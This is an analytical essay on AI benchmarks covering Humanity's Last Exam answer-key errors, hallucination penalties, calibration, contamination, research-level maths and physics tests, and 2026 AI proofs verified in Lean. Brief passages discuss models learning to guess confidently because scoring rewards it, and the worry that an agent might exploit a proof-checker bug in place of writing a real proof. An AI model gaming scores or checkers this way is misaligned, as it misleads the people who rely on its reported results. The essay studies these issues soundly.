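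Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which Phan and colleagues released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, including law, musicology and classical ballet. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a verse of a psalm in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation.

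Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Questions went to review only if several leading models answered them incorrectly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to improve and select. The organizers later looked for questions that a model got right with web search but wrong without it, and removed any whose answers were easy to find.

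The first scores were very low, including 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for OpenAI's o1. The organizers had used both models to filter the questions, which guaranteed low scores, so the results don't measure how much the models knew.

### The disputed answer key

The filter also made errors in the answer key more common. Suppose specialists propose 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer. If the models solve 800 of the 950 sound questions, only 150 of those remain. The 50 faulty questions remain too, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. The share of questions with a wrong official answer rises from 5% to 25%. Human reviewers could catch some of these, but the organizers didn't expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

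In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse announced that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which cites that audit, revises faulty questions and keeps a separate set whose answers are still in dispute. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rose to 25% when they counted every question to which even one expert objected, which explains part of the gap with FutureHouse's estimate. They prefer to use several reviewers and let the question's author reply, because in some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer.

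An expert's objection doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong. But if all the disputed answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85%, and a score of 55% would be about two-thirds of the maximum. To reduce the problem, the organizers maintain a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which they last updated in September 2026. They have also made HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half testing reasoning.

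### Recall and looking things up

A model tested without tools has to answer from what it learned in training. If it can search the web, read pages and run code, its score also reflects how well it searches and judges what it finds. This takes skill. People answering GPQA questions outside their own field got only a third right, even with the whole web available. Tools can also introduce errors, such as when a chatbot misreports a news story it has just retrieved.

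In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online extract from its model card. Many websites discuss HLE's public questions, so Anthropic blocked pages known to do so. It also had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had looked it up in a source about the exam. Tools added only about eight points, probably in part because HLE's organizers had already removed questions that a search easily answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, according to the AGI Society, but its lower score isn't good evidence that it knew less, since the two companies may have allowed different tools and blocked different pages.

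The top entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard scores 54.8% on the original 2,500 questions, plus or minus two points. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a similar score of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, with an older Claude model answering the questions that Fable 5 refused.

The best recent figures are for HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ran in October. Claude Opus 5.5 got 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Opus 5.5 and Astra both got 78% on the reasoning half, so the difference between them comes entirely from the knowledge half, where they got 58% and 50%. With 500 knowledge questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the eight-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

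It makes sense that models' knowledge is now weaker than their reasoning. Developers can train a model to reason better by giving it more problems with checkable answers, but a model can't use reasoning alone to work out how many tendons a hummingbird's tail has.

### Why wrong answers should cost something

Exams test problem solving as well as factual knowledge, so researchers also use large sets of short factual questions. In 2025, Google DeepMind released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 such questions. It is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the OpenAI test that Hendrycks and colleagues used to check for hallucinations. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, covers specialist subjects such as law, health and engineering. Both tests distinguish wrong answers from refusals to guess.

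Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. The first answers every question and gets 60 right. The second gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 40.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 40 / 0 | 55 / 5 / 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| SimpleQA Verified's F1 score | 60 | 69 |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 11% |

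The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of the questions it attempted that it got right. AA-Omniscience's main index is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Its hallucination rate looks only at the questions a model didn't get right, and is the share of those that it answered wrong instead of declining to answer.

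The first model is ahead on accuracy and the second is ahead on the other measures, so the ranking depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, the models tie when 60 − 40*k* = 55 − 5*k*, so *k* = 1/7. The first model is better only if a mistake does less than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true at a pub quiz, where wrong guesses aren't penalized, but a pharmacist checking a dose would want the second model.

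*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three leading models scored above 0 on its index in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively. These figures imply a score near 0 for Grok 4 and about −10 for GPT-5. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June 2026, seven points above the previous leader. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 48 on a slightly revised version of the index.

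A model with an index of 48 could have answered 48% of the questions correctly and declined the rest, or answered 74% correctly and 26% incorrectly, so the index alone doesn't measure how much a model knows. The improvement over the year may therefore come partly from models declining to answer more often and partly from models knowing more.

### Why models guess

The best-known explanation of hallucination is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025). Its first part concerns pretraining. A model can learn the patterns of grammar from many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little basis for telling the true date from any other plausible one. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once,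 a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but the second part of the argument is that tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains an average of 0.3 points by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers who want a high score therefore have a reason to build models that always guess.

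Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is exactly 75% confident, the 0.75 points it gains on average from being right are cancelled by the 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 it loses from being wrong. Answering therefore raises its expected score only when its confidence is above 75%. Subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones is the same rule with a threshold of 50%.

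Test-makers have adopted part of this. In the October version of Artificial Analysis' overall index, not hallucinating on AA-Omniscience counts for 5% of the score, but accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. Scale Labs still ranks models on HLE by accuracy alone, though it asks readers to look at the models' calibration too.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Measuring calibration partly tests whether a model can identify the limits of its knowledge, as the philosophy professor in the Daily Nous discussion can.

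To measure calibration error on HLE, testers ask the model for a confidence level with every answer and group the answers by confidence. For each group, they find the gap between average confidence and accuracy. They square the gaps, average them weighted by group size, and take the square root. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on half the questions and gets 40% of those right, and gives 50% confidence on the other half and gets 50% right. The gaps are 50 and 0 percentage points, and the calibration error is √((50² + 0²)/2), or about 35 points.

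In the first results from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), every model had a calibration error between 73 and 89. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, the most accurate model has a calibration error of 39 and the second most accurate has 20.

The error of 39 may not reflect any improvement in self-knowledge. A model whose stated confidence is always 95% has an error of 90 when it gets 5% of answers right. If its accuracy rises to 55% and its stated confidence stays at 95%, the error drops to 40. The second model's result is more impressive. It gets 46.5% right, so a constant confidence of 95% would give an error of about 48, and its stated confidence must have been much lower than that.

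A model can have a calibration error of zero even if its confidence scores don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right half the time and gives every answer 50% confidence has an error of zero, but a user can't learn from those scores which answers to trust. Kalai and colleagues also point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. If a model gives every answer 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and as high as possible when they are all right.

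### Leaked questions

In 2023, Chunyuan Deng and colleagues tested whether models had seen MMLU's questions by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the missing option word for word 57% of the time. Someone who knows when a treaty was signed usually can't work out which false dates the examiner chose, so this is strong evidence that GPT-4 had seen many of the questions. It doesn't show how much that raised GPT-4's score, because the model may have known many of the answers anyway.

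To measure that effect, researchers need new questions of the same difficulty. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Leaks of that size would matter a lot when comparing two models with similar scores, but they would explain little of the rise on MMLU from 44% to over 90%. The effect could be larger on a test of facts, though, where a model only needs to memorize the answers.

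Outsiders can't tell whether models' gains on Humanity's Last Exam come from memorizing its questions. The organizers kept back a private set of questions to detect models that had memorized the public ones, but Scale Labs does not publish any scores on it. The public questions have been online since early 2025, so they can enter training data directly or through text that other models write about them. The gains on AA-Omniscience are more trustworthy because most of its questions are private. When Artificial Analysis revised the test in October, it removed the questions it had made public.

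### Languages, regions and rare facts

A high average score can hide large gaps in a model's knowledge. The questions in HLE are all in English, even when the subject is a text in Hebrew. In 2024, Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that 28% of the MMLU questions they sampled required knowledge of a particular culture. Of those that required knowledge of geography, 85% were about North America or Europe. A model could therefore score above 90% on MMLU with very little knowledge of a country such as Chad.

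In 2024, Mazda Moayeri and colleagues asked models for World Bank statistics, such as a country's population. The models' errors were about one and a half times as large for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. Newer models probably do better, but the study shows a weakness that an exam with few questions about Africa would not reveal.

One likely cause is how often a fact appears in the training text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in a large trivia set, then tested BLOOM, an open model from 2022. It answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays predicts the same pattern. This pattern suggests that a model will be least reliable about small places, minor figures and languages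 with little text online, where users are also least likely to notice a mistake.

### What broad knowledge proves

Even with these gaps, the leading models have more knowledge of more subjects than any one person. Phan and colleagues give no human score for HLE, but an ecologist who knows hummingbird anatomy would be unable to answer the questions on category theory and Biblical Hebrew. Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence requires less breadth than this. Such breadth counts for much less under Chollet's definition, which divides by the knowledge a system already has.

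Phan and colleagues say that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not alone suggest AGI. Their exam includes no open-ended research, and every question has a short answer that somebody already knows.

The exams are also weak evidence of whether a model is reliable on tasks that everybody can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and close variants of the same task. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception, which more factual knowledge would not fix.

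## What tests show about reasoning

A model that answers an exam question correctly may have worked out the answer or remembered it. Problems with unpublished answers are better tests of reasoning, because a model may know useful methods but can't have memorized the result. In 2026, the best models solved nearly all the problems of this kind in two demanding tests, one in mathematics and one in physics. Models also produced proofs that mathematicians had wanted for decades. These results are the best evidence that models can reason, which is one of the abilities that general intelligence requires in the breadth sense. Other tests suggest that their reasoning breaks down easily, though many of those tests used older models.

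### Unpublished problems

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from specialists. In Tier 4, its hardest part, professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote each problem as a small research project. Each answer is a number or other definite mathematical object that is very hard to guess. A program checks the answer but not the argument behind it. Models can run code and search the web. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* treats this as fair because the problems aren't public.

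GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in one run. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% and its Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, according to an OpenAI comparison reproduced by the software company Vellum. All three scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41, so Astra probably missed only one.

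OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Contamination could therefore have raised Astra's score, but it probably doesn't explain most of it. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI didn't have and only three of the 28 it had, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. Claude Fable 5, a competitor's model, also solved most of the revised set.

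*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the conditions enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. In one problem, the agent has to find a turning point in how a black hole gives up information. A published paper does this for a five-dimensional universe, but the problem has four dimensions. The agent must adapt the equations, write a program to solve them and handle points where the solution breaks down. One of that published paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

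Many physics answers are formulas, which people can write in many equivalent ways. So Chandra and colleagues gave the agents specific values to put into the formulas and graded the resulting numbers automatically. Each agent attempted the set once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
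| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each model was run only once, so a difference of three or four problems may be due to chance. Astra's average cost with web search was $2.33 per problem. It failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved that problem either. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts who wrote those problems then found errors in their own solutions.

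Progress has been fast. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that their research-level problems were mostly unsolved. But Chandra and colleagues describe their own problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends a known result with known techniques. They left out important open questions because they wanted contributors to publish those results directly.

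### The proofs of 2026

Open conjectures are a harder test, because no expert knows in advance which method will work, or whether any will. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model and says it used ideas from a distant field. Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten more results on long-standing problems.

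On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns a problem like seating guests at tables under thousands of rules. Each rule links two guests, and wherever one sits, the rule allows the other only one table. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is NP-hard to distinguish sets of rules of which 99% can be satisfied together from sets of which only 1% can. This means that no efficient program can do it unless a whole class of famously hard problems turns out to be easy. One practical consequence concerns dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. A known method always achieves at least about 88% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

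The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that she compared the text of the new proof to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics", but also said that it introduces a completely new construction. Aaronson, who is married to her, adds that the proof has a formal certificate but that almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs.

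People were also making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumors of the AI proof. The three, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students, published their 95-page paper on September 14. 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese article, says that OpenAI's result was the stronger of the two.

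*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists another result from the same release, a faster way to multiply large matrices (tables of numbers). With the method taught in school, doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by 2³, or 8. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's method reduces it to 9/4, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8.

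On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the year's most famous proof, which he had found with Claude and which proves the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis limits the error in the standard estimate of how many prime numbers lie below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. If the hypothesis holds, the error at that point can't be more than about 1.1 million, and a similar limit applies to every larger number.

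### What was new in the Riemann proof and who contributed it

Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. Suppose the polynomial has degree 1,000 and a twentyfold zero at each solution. It has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most 50 solutions. To confirm that a zero is repeated, you differentiate the polynomial. Nobody knew how to do the same with whole numbers, which have no derivatives.

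Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge thought of combining two very different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the work toward the right setting. There they used a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, to imitate repeated zeros. Claude suggested that, for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude made tens of contributions as surprising as this and "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline in his note runs from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16.

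Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. He thinks AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the whole process. But needing a collaborator is weak evidence against general intelligence, since most mathematicians need collaborators too. His point matters more for deciding how much credit Claude deserves, because the person who picks the approach may do the hardest part.

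Claude had much less help in an earlier attempt. In August, Anthropic reported that it had made progress on determining what share of the relevant points lie where the hypothesis places them. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check its approaches, while the people in charge mostly offered encouragement. The mathematician James Maynard said that approaches of this kind could not lead to a proof of the full hypothesis, because even a result for 100% of the points would allow rare exceptions. The November proof used a different approach, which Alpöge had helped to choose. This supports Marcus's view of Alpöge's contribution, although Claude may also have improved in the meantime.

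### How Lean checked it

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. This is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Readers can therefore know that the theorem is true without following the argument, as long as they know that the code proves the right theorem and that the checker works.

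The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both points and certifies the proof as correct. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had examined it. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not word the hypothesis to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

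Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of writing a real proof. He had never seen an agent do this without being asked, but he wrote a new checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept false proofs. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

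In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding. So far this one hasn't. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The objection is serious if the purpose of mathematics is understanding, but it is much weaker against the claim that a model can reason, because an argument can be valid even if no reader has followed it.

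### Older evidence that reasoning is brittle

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test of whether models depend on familiar wording. They turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates, then made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that understands a problem should do equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

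Scores dropped most when the researchers added a detail that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Details like this lowered the scores of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5 percentage points and the weakest model by about 65. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

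Models' errors on problems with irrelevant details are much better evidence that they can't reason than their errors on problems with new names and numbers. When only names and numbers changed, GPT-4o's score fell by less than a point, which is smaller than the standard error of about two points in its score on the original 100 problems. People don't always ignore irrelevant details either. Around 1980, French researchers told primary school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was, and most of the pupils added the numbers of animals. Children do this partly because the numbers in a school problem usually matter. A model trained on school problems could easily learn the same habit, which is a fault but doesn't mean that the model can't reason.

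In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to about zero as the number grew. As they neared that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help much.

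Alex Lawsen soon replied that some of these failures came from the test itself. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take at least 32,767. At about ten tokens per move, listing them takes around 330,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. Some stopped because of this limit, and the automatic grading counted that as a failure.

A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 6,400 moves, enough for twelve discs (4,095 moves) but not thirteen (8,191). The limit therefore explains the failures from thirteen discs up, but the models were already failing at ten, which needs only about 10,000 tokens. A better explanation for those failures is that a small chance of error on each move adds up. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it completes the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake only 36% of the time. A person writing out a thousand moves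 would probably slip somewhere too. At this length, the test mostly measures how well a model avoids slips, though a system that people trust with long calculations needs to do that as well.

Lawsen also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. With three seats in the boat, at most five pairs can cross, but the researchers had set puzzles with more pairs and marked every answer to them wrong.

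Later tests supported parts of both positions. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models solved solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs, but still had trouble with about eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, even when they could give the moves in stages. That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small model work one move at a time, choosing each move by a vote among several attempts. The system moved 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Voting removed nearly all the slips without making the model any better at reasoning.

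### Changed conditions in the tests of 2026

TheoPhysEval tests research physics roughly as GSM-Symbolic tested school mathematics, since most of its problems are published calculations with something changed. Some models made the kind of mistake that Mirzadeh and colleagues would expect. On the black-hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the published paper and used its formulas for five dimensions, although the problem has four. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting data from a paper instead of the data in the question. It didn't make that mistake without web search, so the mistake came from reading the paper. GPT-6 Astra avoided these errors.

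Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested the effect of changed conditions more directly. They gave five models 63 problems that ask for a published result in theoretical physics and 43 that ask what follows if the theory's assumptions change. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and from 19% to 74% on the changed problems, which the models first attempted without tools. So the lowest-scoring model on the changed problems did at least 30 points worse than it did on the published results, and the highest-scoring one did at least six points better. These gaps are only rough, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. But the highest-scoring model's improvement suggests that changed conditions are not a problem for language models in general.

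Even the best models can still be inconsistent on repeated attempts and close variants of easy tasks, as Kelly and colleagues found.

### Whether success depends on checkable answers

Mathematics and theoretical physics are unusual because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Developers can use such checks to reward correct answers automatically during training, and the checks can also help when a model is working on a problem. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on 1% of its attempts. If a proof checker such as Lean can pick out the valid ones, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding one. Without a checker, the user has 300 attempted proofs and doesn't know which, if any, are valid.

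OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI Math Collection* notes that some of the results had no formal proof and that some of those "could have issues". The next day, according to 虎嗅网, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 because of errors with plus and minus signs. Those 17 were 2.4% of the total, and mathematicians had not yet had time to read most of the manuscripts.

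But the best models don't always need a checker while they work. In TheoPhysEval, the agents could test their calculations with code but had no access to the official answers, and Astra still got 49 of 50 right in a single run. Training on checkable problems may have given it habits that carry over, such as solving a problem in two ways and comparing the results. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". It is harder to find out whether the ability extends to things that nobody can definitely test, because researchers need some way to recognize a good answer.

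In physics, a program can grade the answer to a calculation, but not the earlier work of building a theory, choosing an interesting question about it and turning that question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues say that agents asked for new research problems tend to dwell on details that people find dull, and that agents are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard. They acknowledge that these are impressions from using the agents, not measurements. Even a calculation with the correct final number can have a gap in its argument. PHYRD grades the parts of each solution against a rubric, and Zhang and colleagues found conceptual errors and missing arguments even when the models had tools.

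In medicine, Suhana Bedi and colleagues found in 2025 that models relied partly on recognizing the expected answer. They took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A doctor who knew why the other options were wrong could still answer correctly. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3. DeepSeek-R1's smaller drop suggests that newer reasoning models may hardly be affected. The study also had no human comparison, and doctors may find the altered questions harder too.

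Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The judges' decisions depended on sympathy, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. People who think judges should apply the rules strictly will prefer the model's reasoning, while those who value a judge's sense of justice may prefer the judges'. An answer key can't settle this disagreement, so developers can't simply train a model to give the correct verdict.

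Questions about causes fall somewhere in between. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues wrote 10,000 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and calculated the answers from formal rules. GPT-4 got about 62% right, or 70% when a prompt led it through the steps; guessing would get about half right. Developers can now train models on as many questions like these as they want. But the questions state which things can influence which, while a city that wants to know whether its new bike lanes reduced accidents has to work that out and may never learn whether its conclusion was right.

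### Whether models only retrieve

The proofs of 2026 refute the claim that models can only retrieve answers people have already written down. Nobody had written down a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and Lean would have rejected text that only resembled one. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence because Alpöge guided the work, but the Erdős counterexample came from a model. TheoPhysEval also counts against the claim, on a smaller scale, since nobody had published its answers.

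The models still rely heavily on memory to do this. Most of the agents in TheoPhysEval did nearly as well without web search, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. They say a person couldn't start one of the problems without looking up the paper that explains the notation. The models also have to adapt the formulas they recall, and the weaker ones often failed to do so.

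A more modest claim is that models only recombine methods that people invented. TheoPhysEval is consistent with this, because its problems need only known techniques. The proofs are harder to classify. Applying ideas from a distant field to Erdős's problem is a kind of recombination, but mathematicians have won prizes for the same thing. Moshkovitz described a construction as completely new, which counts against the claim more directly, but she was commenting soon after the proof came out and found much of the text unclear.

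Mathematicians have to understand a proof to decide how much of it is new, and Lean can't do that for them. They have made the most progress in understanding an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that allows larger errors in the count of primes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

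## Whether scores on different tests share a common factor

The models that proved open conjectures in 2026 also write programs, answer questions about obscure anatomy and hold conversations. These abilities could all depend on one general capacity, or they could be separate abilities that developers improved at the same time. Spearman asked the same question about schoolchildren, and this section uses "general intelligence" as he did, to mean a common factor behind different abilities.

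### How psychologists infer *g*

The positive correlations Spearman found also appear across a wide range of modern tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average at 0.45 to 0.50. To measure *g*, psychologists calculate the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people. According to Krakauer, it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. Independently designed sets of tests rank people on *g* in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.95.

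Psychologists disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. Spearman thought *g* reflected a kind of mental energy. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that tests would correlate even if the mind consisted of many small, independent abilities and each test drew on a random selection of them. If each test draws on half of the abilities, any two tests have about half their abilities in common, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the average correlation in people, so we can't tell from the correlations alone whether Spearman or Thomson was right. A third theory is that abilities help one another develop, as when learning to read makes it easier to learn history.

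### The calculation for models

To apply the method to language models, researchers treat each model as a test-taker:

1. They make a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark.
2. They standardize each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a benchmark with widely spread scores from counting for more than the others.
3. They calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. With K benchmarks, this gives a K × K correlation matrix.
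4. They find the matrix's eigenvalues, λ1, λ2 and so on, from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue belongs to a component, which is a weighted total of the standardized scores, and measures how much variation that component captures. The eigenvalues add up to K, because each standardized benchmark contributes 1.
5. They divide the largest eigenvalue by the total. The result, λ1/Σλ, is the first component's share of the variation.

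If every pair of K benchmarks has the same positive correlation, r, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + (K − 1)r. Dividing it by K gives the share of variance that the first component explains. For twelve tests that all correlate at 0.45, the eigenvalue is 1 + 11 × 0.45 = 5.95, and the share is 5.95/12, or about 50%, which is in the usual range for people.

Krakauer ran a principal component analysis on 19 models that had scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). The largest eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a possible 5, so the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Five tests would give the same result if every pair correlated at about 0.88. To check whether chance could explain this, Krakauer shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, which breaks any link between the tests.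 Only 5% of the shuffles gave a first eigenvalue above 2.06, or 41% of the variance.

### Larger samples

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They used 12 tests, nine of which were groups of questions from MMLU. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

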